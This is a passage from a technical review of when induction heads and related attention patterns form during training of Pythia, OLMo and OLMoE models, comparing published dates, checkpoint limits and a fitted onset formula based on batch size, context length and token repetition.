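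A rising learning rate can steepen a loss curve by itself. In plain gradient descent, one small step changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta_t\,\lVert g_t \rVert^2$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. If the learning rate rises in a straight line, it doubles between steps 500 and 1,000. Unless $\lVert g_t \rVert^2$ falls by half over the same steps, the loss will be falling faster at step 1,000 than at step 500, even if no new mechanism has formed. Pythia uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so the formula does not apply exactly. But a higher learning rate still produces larger updates.

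*Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* confirms that changing the warm-up alone can change the loss curve. It compares runs of 20,000 steps with warm-ups of 0, 100 and 500 steps. The run with the 500-step warm-up improved fastest and reached the lowest loss on held-out text. The comparison does not test for a bump.

The one-layer model in the 2022 series of small models had no bump, so the warm-up alone can't have produced the bump. But larger updates may still have helped the heads form sooner and made the bump steeper.

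Pythia has no one-layer model for such a comparison. The extra runs don't solve the problem either, because van der Wal and colleagues changed the starting weights and the data but kept the same learning-rate schedule. If all ten runs had a bump at the same step, that would rule out chance as the cause, but not the warm-up. Comparing sizes is also difficult, because Biderman and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.00012 for the 12-billion-parameter one. A smaller bump in the larger model could reflect its lower learning rate. The clearest test would be to train the same model with several warm-up lengths and see whether the bump moves.

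### Other changes around the same point

A second complication is that many properties of Pythia models change at about step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' answers to multiple-choice questions stop being random around then. They also trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors to predict features such as parts of speech and sentence structure. These classifiers began to improve at about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

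The same classifiers show how much the internal vectors change from one checkpoint to the next. This change peaks around step 2,000 and then declines, roughly following the learning rate. Some of the earlier increase may come from the spacing of the checkpoints, because the number of updates between checkpoints grows until step 2,000.

Van der Wal and colleagues also grouped checkpoints into five states using summary statistics of their weights. They describe the first switch between states as happening around step 1,000, but their averages range from step 2,000 in the 160-million-parameter model to step 18,000 in the 410-million-parameter one. By these averages, the weights as a whole change state after the behaviour changes.

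*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, found that the weights in Pythia's MLP blocks move away from their initial bell-shaped distribution within the first few thousand steps. The post suggests a link to the steep early fall in loss, but its checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, too coarse to connect the shift with a bump. It also reports several changes at around the 20th checkpoint and suggests they might mark the end of the warm-up. That is probably wrong, since the 20th checkpoint is at about step 20,000, roughly ten times later than van der Wal and colleagues place the end of the warm-up.

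### The peak in the fit to human reading times

A different kind of change comes from research on how people read. People tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so a language model's probabilities can help predict reading times. For this, researchers use the surprisal of a word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. They fit one statistical model of reading times with surprisal and one without it, and measure the improvement:

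$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{base+surprisal}} - LL_{\text{base}}$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the statistical model fits the reading times better. Oh and Schuler found earlier that in every Pythia model the improvement in fit peaks at around 2 billion tokens and then shrinks, even though the language model keeps getting better at predicting text.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, proposed that the peak comes from the formation of specialised heads, and that the figure of 2 billion tokens is a coincidence. This is a separate study from the one by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider. They compared Pythia models with small GPT-2-style models that they trained with various batch sizes, so that the heads formed at very different times. They dated the transition in two ways:

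- **Induction heads:** the first checkpoint at which the prefix-matching score passes a threshold.
- **Syntactic attention:** the first checkpoint at which attention from words to their grammatical partners, such as from a noun to its verb, passes a threshold.

In three of the four collections of reading times, the peaks moved with both dates, over about three orders of magnitude in tokens. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking collection with some known errors in its data. In Pythia, the match can only be approximate because the checkpoints nearest to 2 billion tokens are far apart.

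This agreement does not show that induction heads cause the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time and tested whether removing those with high prefix-matching scores improved the fit to reading times most. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model at 2 billion tokens, it did for one collection of reading times, with a correlation of 0.7 between score and improvement. But the correlation was generally negative in their GPT-2-style models. More than half of the checkpoints had no significant correlation, and no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

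They then tried to stop the heads from forming. In two-layer models, they added a penalty during training for either syntactic attention or induction-style attention:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \alpha(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the usual loss, $P(i)$ contains the positions that the unwanted kind of head would attend to from position $i$, and $\alpha$ is the attention to those positions. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty. For induction, applying the penalty on artificial sequences of repeated random tokens reduced prefix-matching scores almost to zero and weakened in-context learning.

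Both penalties reduced the decline in at least some cases, but the syntactic one worked better. At the end of training, it tended to give a better fit than ordinary training on all four collections. The induction penalty had mixed results and made the fit worse on MECO at both strengths. The models without attention layers had no decline at the point where the one-layer and two-layer models began theirs. One-layer models can't form ordinary induction heads, so their decline must have another cause. One possible cause is syntactic attention, at least some of which may need only a single layer.

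Aoyama and Wilcox dated the transition using attention, not the loss curve, so they didn't measure the bump. But their results weaken the assumption that induction heads cause whatever changes at that point. Their measure of syntactic attention comes from a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. That study's title begins "Sudden drops in the loss" and refers to the learning of syntax.

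### How far the bump identifies induction heads

For small models, the evidence favours induction heads as the main cause of the bump. Ordinary one-layer models have neither the bump nor induction heads, but a one-layer model with smeared keys does go through the transition. A general improvement in grammar or word meaning would also not readily explain why a model gets worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs".

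Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction may produce only part of the bump in larger models, if other combinations of heads form at the same time. The Pythia results are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that the rising learning rate speeds up many kinds of learning at once.

More runs of the same kind won't separate these explanations. If every run changes in the same way at the same step, there is no variation to compare. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that early changes may be too consistent across their runs to show which ones are connected, and suggest that researchers may need to intervene in training.

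A more direct test would split the loss into two curves, one for tokens that complete a repeated pair and one for all other tokens. If induction heads alone produce the bump, the second curve should stay smooth. Another test is to train with the penalty on induction-style attention, which largely prevents the heads from forming without changing the warm-up or the number of layers. Any bump that remained would need a different explanation.

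## When induction heads appear in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Few measurements of the loss bump have been published for the public runs, so researchers date the induction heads in these runs by scoring heads at saved checkpoints. Three studies have done this for Pythia, and one of them also covers OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The dates range from about 2 billion to 23 billion tokens, but much of that spread comes from which checkpoints the researchers chose and how many induction heads they required before recording a date. Pythia 1B had at least one strong induction head by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. OLMoE's heads formed within the first 20 billion tokens, but the public checkpoints don't allow a more precise date.

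### The reported dates

Tigges and colleagues scored the heads that Pythia models use for two simple tasks and found that induction heads emerge in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the average prefix-matching score of the top 2 percent of heads rises at around step 1,000. Xu, in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dated the formation of induction heads to the first checkpoint at which at least three heads have an induction selectivity of 50 or more.

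| Study | Model | Measure | Threshold | Nearest checkpoints (steps) | Reported step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Induction score of heads in task circuits | None stated | 512, 1,000, 2,000 | about 1,000 | soon after 2 billion |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Mean induction score of the top 2% of heads | None stated | 8 in the whole run | about 1,000 | about 2.1 billion |
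| Xu | Pythia 1B | Induction selectivity | Three heads at 50 | 512, 3,000 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | Induction selectivity | Three heads at 50 | 5,000, 11,000 | 11,000 | 23 billion |
| Xu | OLMoE 1B-7B | Induction selectivity | Three heads at 50 | 5,000 (the first available) | 5,000 | 20 billion |

The step in the first row and the token count in the second are conversions, at 2.1 million tokens per step.

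Each of Xu's dates marks the first checkpoint where the researchers saw induction heads, so the heads formed between that checkpoint and the previous one they examined. They formed between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, between 10 and 23 billion in OLMo 1B, and within the first 20 billion in OLMoE.

The two earlier studies also have limits. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads that belonged to a task circuit, and they warn that circuits found before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful, so they could have missed an induction head that formed before the model could do either task. Yin and Steinhardt's top 2 percent amounts to one head in the 70-million-parameter model, two or three in Pythia 1B and about 20 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their date of "around step 1,000" is also rough, because they used only eight checkpoints for the whole run.

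### Why Xu's date for Pythia is later

Xu's main set of checkpoints for Pythia 1B has none between step 512 and step 3,000, by which point the model has trained on nearly six times as many tokens. Xu acknowledges the gap and writes that separating events within it would require more closely spaced checkpoints. EleutherAI had already published two checkpoints in that range, at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

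Xu used one of them elsewhere in the same paper, to check how large a selectivity can arise by chance. The method is to measure each head's attention to a randomly chosen position instead of the true induction target. The 99th percentile of these chance values serves as a noise floor. Xu calculated it at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, with 500 random draws at each:

| Step | Noise floor (99th percentile) | Largest chance value | Largest true selectivity | Heads above the noise floor |
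|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.33 | 125.47 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256.15 | 177.59 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74.16 | 192.35 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 767.51 | 152.02 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482.27 | 181.60 | 33 |

At step 1,000, one head had a selectivity of 125, above the threshold of 50. Xu's main analysis found no head above the threshold at step 512, and its next checkpoint was step 3,000. The first head must therefore have crossed between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. The table doesn't show how many other heads had crossed by step 1,000, so the third head could have crossed anywhere between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens.

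The value of 125 is unlikely to be noise, since it is 85 times the noise floor at that checkpoint and 17 times the largest chance value. The largest chance value is much less useful at later checkpoints, because a few heads concentrate their attention on one position and a random draw sometimes lands on it. Xu therefore uses the 99th percentile, which stays between 1.45 and 2.08 throughout.

Xu describes the heads above the noise floor as an induction-active circuit that grows over training. That description is somewhat too strong, because a head with a selectivity of 2 puts less than 1 percent of its attention on the induction target. The increase from 20 heads to 33 between steps 1,000 and 5,000 still suggests that weaker induction-like attention kept spreading to more heads after the first strong head formed.

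One entry in Xu's table of how early each final induction head appears is probably a mistake. It lists one of Pythia's three heads as present at 0.5 billion tokens, but elsewhere Xu reports that no head passes before about 6 billion, and the strongest of the three had a selectivity of only 0.2 at 0.54 billion.

Apart from that entry, the three Pythia studies agree well. Two put the change near 2.1 billion tokens, and the third finds a strong induction head by then. Xu's date appears three times as late because Xu skipped two checkpoints and, possibly, waited for three heads to form.

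### One head from start to finish

The strongest induction head at the end of Pythia 1B's training is L4·H4 (layer 4, head 4, both counted from zero). Xu tracked its induction selectivity and its participation ratio, which describes how varied the head's output is. The steps below are converted from Xu's token counts, and the table omits two very early checkpoints.

| Step | Tokens | Induction selectivity | Participation ratio |
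|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 1.0 | 1.96 |
| 64 | 134 million | 1.0 | 2.58 |
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.2 | 27.35 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 3.9 | 13.21 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 171.8 | 48.05 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 150.7 | 35.62 |
| 38,000 | 80 billion | 147.9 | 26.38 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 181.6 | 28.29 |

A selectivity of 1 means the head gives the target the same attention as any other position. L4·H4 starts at 1, and at 0.54 billion tokens it gives the target only a fifth of an even share. By 1.07 billion tokens it has started to favour the target, but gives it only about 1.5 percent of its attention. At the next checkpoint its selectivity is 172. Selectivity dips slightly over the following 73 billion tokens and ends at its highest value.

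At 6.3 billion tokens, L4·H4 has a selectivity of 172, which probably means that it puts about 40 percent of its attention on the target. The share is probably slightly higher at the end. These estimates assume that the baseline is the head's own average attention to other positions. Xu's printed formula for the baseline would make a selectivity of 172 equal to 67 percent, but the chance values of 482 and 768 exceed that formula's limit of 255.

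Xu doesn't name the head that had reached a selectivity of 125 by step 1,000. It could be L4·H4, or L5·H7, which was almost as selective at step 3,000 (164). Interpolating smoothly between L4·H4's values on either side of the gap, on log-log axes, gives only about 16 at step 1,000. So either L4·H4 rose much more suddenly than that, or another head reached 125 first.

For a head like this one, any threshold between 4 and 171 gives the same date, because the selectivity crosses that whole range between two adjacent checkpoints. The choice of threshold matters more for heads that develop slowly. OLMoE's L9·H8 has a selectivity of 25 at the first public checkpoint and eventually reaches 165, so thresholds of 20 and 50 would give different dates.

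The cut-off of 50 comes from an ablation test on a different model, the 410-million-parameter Pythia. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed every head above that cut-off, and the model's accuracy on the induction test fell to zero. Xu later repeated the test with several cut-offs on the three larger models. For OLMoE, a cut-off of 30 to 50 worked best and selected four heads. For Pythia 1B, the best cut-off was lower, between 10 and 30, and selected six to eleven heads. For OLMo, the best cut-off was 100, and only two heads passed it. All of these tests used fully trained models, so they don't establish which cut-off best identifies working heads when they first form.

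### The spectral measure that rises first

L4·H4's participation ratio rises tenfold between 134 million and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head shows any sign of induction. Xu proposes the measure as an early sign that a head is specialising. To calculate it, Xu records the head's output at the last token of each of the 2,000 test sequences. The outputs form a matrix with one row per sequence, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the outputs extend in each of several independent directions. The participation ratio is

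$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share belonging to direction $i$. The result is roughly the number of directions the head uses. If all the outputs lie along one direction, it is 1. If four directions have equal shares, it is 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.6, because one direction dominates. In Pythia 1B the maximum is 256, the length of a head's output vector. (Many researchers use the name "participation ratio" for a related quantity, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, and call Xu's version the effective rank.)

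A head that spreads its attention evenly over a long random sequence outputs nearly the same average every time, which would explain L4·H4's low starting value. Once a head attends to particular tokens, its output varies with them. After 0.54 billion training tokens, L4·H4 had apparently started to attend to particular tokens, but these were not yet the induction targets.

Xu puts the lead at about twelvefold, since the participation ratio was high at 0.54 billion tokens and the selectivity passed 50 at 6.3 billion. But the checkpoints are too far apart to support such a specific figure. The participation ratio rose between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and the selectivity passed 50 between 1.07 and 6.3 billion, so the lead could be anywhere from twofold to 47-fold. The participation ratio also halved between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens, so it doesn't climb steadily until the heads form.

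Xu checked ten final induction heads across the three models and found that the participation ratio was high in all of them at or before the checkpoint where selectivity passed 50. This condition is weak for OLMoE, because a head whose selectivity had already passed 50 at the first public checkpoint can meet it without the ratio having risen first. The sample also includes only heads that became induction heads. Using the participation ratio for prediction would require knowing how often it rises in heads that never become induction heads.

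The measure also can't identify a head's job. It rises in previous-token heads and in heads that become attention sinks. In Pythia's first layer, heads start with a value of around 60 before they have learned anything, and then fall. To reduce the influence of such brief or random highs, Xu ranks heads by their total over training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\text{PR}_t - 1,\, 0)\,\Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

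In the models with about a billion active parameters, even this ranking puts attention sinks and general-purpose heads from the first two layers above the induction heads. Xu acknowledges the problem and uses selectivity to pick out the induction heads.

The ranking works better in a small model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories, with an added task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. The ranking found the important heads in each run without any information about the task. In one run, removing four of them lowered accuracy from about 96 to 20 percent, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. This is good evidence that the measure can find specialised heads in a small model with one artificial task. In the larger public models, the measure indicates that a head's output has become more varied, and researchers need another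 test to find out why.

### Three dates for OLMo

Xu gives three different dates for OLMo 1B, at 2, 10 and 23 billion tokens. They mostly refer to different milestones:

- **2 billion tokens (step 1,000):** one of the three heads that are induction heads at the end of training has passed the threshold.
- **10 billion (step 5,000):** two of those three have passed it.
- **23 billion (step 11,000):** three heads of any kind have passed it.

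The last two are hard to reconcile fully. The third of the final heads, L12·H8, passes the selectivity threshold of 50 only at the last checkpoint, where it reaches 56. So the third head at 23 billion tokens must have been a different one that later dropped below the threshold. Yet Xu reports no clear case of an OLMo head losing its induction behaviour. Perhaps one head stayed close to the threshold and crossed it twice, or perhaps the figure of 23 billion is wrong.

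Xu also gives 10 billion tokens as the point at which induction first appears in OLMo, defined as the first checkpoint where any head passes. This contradicts Xu's entry at 2 billion tokens, which lists one passing head. The earlier date is more likely to be right. The first set of OLMo heads to pass has a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 with the final set of three, and none of the first set drops out, so the first set must contain exactly one head. That matches the entry at 2 billion tokens, whereas there should already be two heads at 10 billion.

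If so, the date for OLMo's first induction head is another upper bound, because step 1,000 is the first public checkpoint. It would also be no later than the date for Pythia 1B. OLMo does seem slower to add more strong heads, since Pythia had at least five by 6.3 billion tokens and OLMo never reaches five. Requiring three heads is a particularly strict test for OLMo, because two heads account for nearly all of the effect Xu measured by ablation.

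*Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), has a code example that labels the step-1,000 checkpoint as 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues give the same figure, but the length of the full run implies 2 billion. The card also announces checkpoints every 1,000 steps, so researchers should be able to narrow Xu's interval of 10 to 23 billion tokens to one about 2 billion tokens wide.

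No one can narrow the date in this way for OLMoE, because its first released checkpoint is at about 20 billion tokens. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) state in *OLMoE* that they released one every 5,000 steps. At least five heads already pass Xu's threshold at that first checkpoint, and they could have formed at 2 billion tokens or at 19 billion. The later date would be surprising, because Muennighoff and colleagues found in a controlled comparison that a mixture-of-experts model needed only about a third as many tokens as an ordinary one to reach the same performance, though they didn't measure induction heads.

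These uncertainties affect one of Xu's main conclusions, that attention sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE. Xu compares the date at which a model has three induction heads with the date at which half of all its heads are sinks, which is 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE. If OLMo had three induction heads by 10 billion tokens, its ratio would rise from 11.5 to 26, and if it had them by 2 billion, the ratio would be about 130. The sink dates are uncertain too, because they are also the first checkpoints past a threshold. OLMo's share of sinks passed half between 117 and 264 billion tokens, which could cut each of its ratios by more than half. In OLMoE, sinks made up 42 percent of heads at 104 billion tokens and 51 percent at 419 billion. Its ratio of 21 could therefore be as low as about 5, or far higher if its induction heads formed well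 before 20 billion tokens. Half of all heads is also a much higher threshold than three heads, and 3.5 percent of OLMoE's heads are already sinks at its first checkpoint. The evidence supports the claim that sinks become widespread much later, but it doesn't show whether the first sink or the first induction head came earlier in OLMoE.

A similar mismatch makes OLMo's previous-token heads appear to form late. Xu dates them to 117 billion tokens, when the model reaches 30 such heads. This is well after the induction heads that should depend on them form, but an induction head may need only one previous-token head.

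### What the models were trained on

Xu states that OLMo 1B and OLMoE were both trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text, while Pythia was trained on the Pile. Xu therefore treats Pythia versus OLMo as a comparison of training data, and OLMo versus OLMoE as a comparison of architecture with the data held fixed.

AI2's model cards list different training datasets for OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The OLMo 1B card lists version 1.7 of Dolma, while *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024) lists OLMoE-mix. Muennighoff and colleagues describe OLMoE-mix as the main web portion of DCLM combined with code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, some of it taken from Dolma 1.7, so the two models share some sources.

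The difference in training data is large enough to affect benchmark scores. An earlier version of *OLMoE* (2024) includes a controlled comparison in which models trained on OLMoE-mix did better than models trained on Dolma 1.7 on all three benchmarks. The comparison has no results for induction heads.

A difference in timing between OLMo and OLMoE could come from the data, the architecture or the batch size, which is about twice as large for OLMoE. Pythia and OLMo differ in their data, but OLMo also has twice as many heads per layer and was trained on passages twice as long. None of Xu's comparisons isolates a single cause, and the estimates of when induction heads form are too imprecise to show that the timing differs.

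A newer release should let researchers date more precisely when induction heads form in an OLMo-type model. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes frequent checkpoints from early in training, which would let researchers score the heads at much shorter intervals. The result would apply to OLMo 2, but not necessarily to the July 2024 model.

### Whether the date depends on model size

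Tigges and colleagues conclude that induction heads and several other kinds of heads emerge after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. Yin and Steinhardt's results are consistent with this, with induction heads appearing near step 1,000 in all seven of their Pythia models. Olsson and colleagues had already reported that induction heads formed during the same window of training across their own models.

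"Similar" is only approximate here, because the public Pythia checkpoints nearest the change are at 1.07, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. If one model formed its induction heads at 1.1 billion tokens and another at 2 billion, both would first show them at the 2.1-billion-token checkpoint (step 1,000), so the checkpoints could hide a nearly twofold difference.

Even so, a twofold difference would be small compared with the range of model sizes, since the largest model in Yin and Steinhardt's study has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the date when induction heads form varies with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^a$, a change of less than a factor of two over that range requires $a$ to be between about −0.15 and 0.15. A date proportional to the square root of model size would change tenfold, and even eight checkpoints should reveal that. A strong dependence on size is therefore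 unlikely within Pythia, though a weak one remains possible.

The reason the dates are so close is less clear. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful, and all Pythia models see the same text. But the models also share a batch size and training data order, and any of these could explain the close dates. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model family and can't tell whether their results extend to others. OLMo 1B and OLMoE don't help settle this, because both use about 1 billion parameters per token.

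The largest Pythia models may also behave differently. Tigges and colleagues found that models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were the fastest to learn a task that involves completing a sentence with the right person's name. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it at a pace closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model. The task relies partly on induction heads, so one possible explanation is that these heads form later in the two largest models. Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in those two models because of the compute required, and Yin and Steinhardt stopped at 6.9 billion parameters, so none of the three studies shows when induction heads form in Pythia 12B.

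## What sets the date of formation

The Pythia models all share a batch size, a passage length and a data order, so comparing them can't show what sets the date. In a 2026 ICML paper, Aoyama and colleagues changed such settings separately in small models that they trained from scratch. They found that the date depends mainly on how many passages the model reads per update and how long the passages are. Repetition in the text mostly affects how steeply the heads' scores rise afterwards, but the heads don't form at all if there is too little of it.

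### A formula for the onset

Most of the models in the study have 50 million parameters, two layers and eight heads per layer. They were trained on a billion tokens of English web text. The batch size $B$ is the number of sequences a model processes before each update, and the context size $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. One series had a fixed context size of 1,024 tokens and batch sizes from 4 to 512. Another had a fixed batch size of 16 and context sizes from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

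To date the heads, Aoyama and colleagues took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve. The score stays flat at first, then climbs, then levels off. They define the emergence point as the first knot, where the flat line meets the climbing one. Across 35 models, the number of updates $U$ before this point is roughly

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

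Each update covers $BC$ tokens, so multiplying by $BC$ gives the number of tokens seen:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Pythia has $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, so $B^{0.37}$ is about 13 and $C^{0.62}$ is about 113. $U$ is therefore 574,000 divided by 1,469, or about 390 steps, which is 0.82 billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens per step.

Step 390 is earlier than the observed dates for Pythia 1B, whose first strong induction head appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. Both can be right, because the knot marks where the score starts to climb, and a head passes a threshold such as 50 times the baseline only later. It takes longer still for three heads to pass. L4·H4 is consistent with this explanation, since it had begun to favour the induction target by step 512 but was still far below the threshold.

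According to the formula, a larger batch makes the heads form earlier when measured in updates but later when measured in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by 23 percent but increases the number of tokens by 55 percent. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35 percent and increases tokens by 30 percent. This is one reason formation dates in tokens are hard to compare across training runs.

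### How well the formula fits

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include tokens per update as a factor, and that factor varies about 4,000-fold across the models. Even a poor prediction of the number of updates would give a fairly good prediction of the number of tokens.

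The researchers also used cross-validation, which is a harder test. They fitted the formula to 28 of the models, predicted the number of updates for the other seven, and repeated this until they had predicted all 35. The $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. This is still good, although many of the held-out models probably had the same batch and context size as a model used for fitting, as all six Pythia models do. The Pythia models are also among the 35, so the figure of 390 steps is not an independent prediction.

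To check for chance variation, the researchers trained the 50-million-parameter model with two more random seeds in six settings, making three seeds in total. The observed numbers of updates below come from their averages, which they give as logarithms, and the last column comes from the formula.

| Batch size | Context size | Observed updates | Tokens | Updates from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
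| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 28 million | 6,610 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 million | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 million | 1,820 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 813 | 426 million | 776 |

Emergence times vary little across seeds, with standard deviations of about 2 to 16 percent. The formula's errors are larger, with the heads emerging 58 percent later than predicted in one setting and 25 percent earlier in another.

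The formula also overestimates the benefit of moving to the larger context and batch sizes. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context reduced the number of updates before formation by 11 percent, while the formula gives 35 percent. Going from batches of 128 to 512 reduced it by 16 percent, while the formula gives 40 percent. The benefit of more tokens per update therefore seems to shrink at the larger settings, which are closest to real pretraining. Refitting the formula to the six settings changes the batch exponent from −0.37 to −0.47 and the context exponent from −0.62 to −0.59, which moves the predicted onset for Pythia from 390 steps to about 330.

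A better test would use models that were not used in the fit. The small models from the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues are good candidates, because their checkpoints are close together. They were trained on about a million tokens per update in passages of up to 8,192 tokens, so $B$ is about 128. The formula therefore predicts an onset at about 360 updates, or 0.37 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues reported a transition from about 1 to 3 billion tokens. An onset should come before the main transition, but a gap this large suggests that the formula predicts too early an onset for very long contexts.

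OLMo 1B is a weaker test. Its passages are twice as long as Pythia's and it trains on about the same number of tokens per step, so the predicted onset is about 330 steps. Xu seems to have found a strong head at step 1,000, which is consistent with that prediction but also with any other onset before step 1,000.

The learning rate could explain part of the mismatch with the 2022 models. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with the same peak learning rate and a warm-up over the first 1 percent of training, or 10 million tokens. In the 2022 models, the warm-up lasted for 1.5 billion tokens. Pythia's published configurations set it to 1 percent of the 143,000 steps, or 1,430 steps, while van der Wal and colleagues give a figure of roughly 2,000. Based on the published configurations, Pythia's learning rate at step 390 was therefore about 27 percent of its peak. The formula has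 no term for the learning rate, and the experiments don't show how much a slower warm-up would delay the heads.

### Whether model size matters

Aoyama and colleagues first included model size in the formula, then dropped it because it made no significant difference. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Within that interval, a model with 100 times as many parameters could need anywhere from 45 percent fewer updates to 78 percent more. This rules out a strong effect of size but not a moderate one, and the Pythia checkpoints can't show much more than that.

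There is little evidence that the formula holds for large models. The models trained for the paper have 50, 125 or 350 million parameters. Above that, the only evidence comes from four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. All four have the same batch and context size, so they can't show whether the exponents for batch and context hold at that scale. The full range, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, is a factor of about 140, or just over two orders of magnitude, not the more than three that the paper claims.

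### The date and the slope

The study distinguishes "shifting", a change in when the score starts to climb, from "slanting", a change in how steeply it climbs.

| Change | Updates before the onset | Slope after the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | Fewer | No clear effect |
| Longer context | Fewer | Steeper |
| More passages with repeated pairs | No significant effect | Steeper |

For the last row, the researchers kept the batch and context size fixed and selected natural passages so that between 30 and 100 percent of them contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. No induction heads formed at 30 percent. At the other levels, more repetition gave a steeper climb and stronger heads.

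Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens per update shifts the date of formation, and the rate of repetition changes the slope. A longer context does both because it adds tokens to each update and gives pairs more room to repeat.

The date of formation probably doesn't depend only on the number of tokens per update. If it did, the batch and context exponents would be equal. Instead, a model that reads 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update should need about 1,800 updates, while one that reads 512 sequences of 64 tokens should need about 4,300, even though both read 32,768 tokens per update. The extra repetition in longer sequences may also help the heads form earlier. In the repetition experiment, the correlation between repetition and the date was −0.64, which is not statistically significant with only seven settings, but is not evidence that repetition has no effect.

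### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

An induction head can help only if a token occurs again and is followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues measure these two conditions separately. Frequency is the share of all tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence "fig owl tin jar fig owl cup tin jar pen", four of the ten tokens are repeats (the second "fig", "owl", "tin" and "jar"), so the frequency is 0.4. The second "fig" and the second "tin" are each followed by the same token as the first time, but the second "owl" and the second "jar" are each followed by a different one. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

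To control frequency and reliability, the researchers generated artificial text. They counted which tokens follow which in web text, used those counts to generate 64-token sequences, and forced the second half of each sequence to have the chosen values. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of frequency and reliability.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. No induction heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when 90 percent of the tokens in the second half were repeats, but a frequency of 0.1 was enough when reliability was 0.3 or higher. Nine percent of tokens complete a repeated pair both at a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 and at a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, yet induction heads form only in the second case. One likely reason is that copying gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten when reliability is 0.1, so the model gains little from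 learning to copy.

The researchers summarise the boundary with a fitted curve:

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

At frequency $P_A$, the best head should reach a prefix-matching score of one half when the reliability is $P_B$. The required reliability is about 0.2 at a frequency of 0.5 and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01.

This curve does not hold for natural text. In the web text used for the main experiments, 64-token passages have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, but the curve would require a reliability of 0.3. Natural text falls far short even after adjusting for the fact that the artificial repetition occurs only in the second half of each sequence, and the formula predicts a score near zero. Yet models trained on natural passages of this length do form induction heads.

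The problem may come from using averages. Every token in the artificial text is equally likely to repeat, while repetition in natural text is uneven. A passage may repeat a name or a line of code many times and little else, so copying can be very reliable for some tokens even if the average is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether uniform repetition is a sensible model of natural language.

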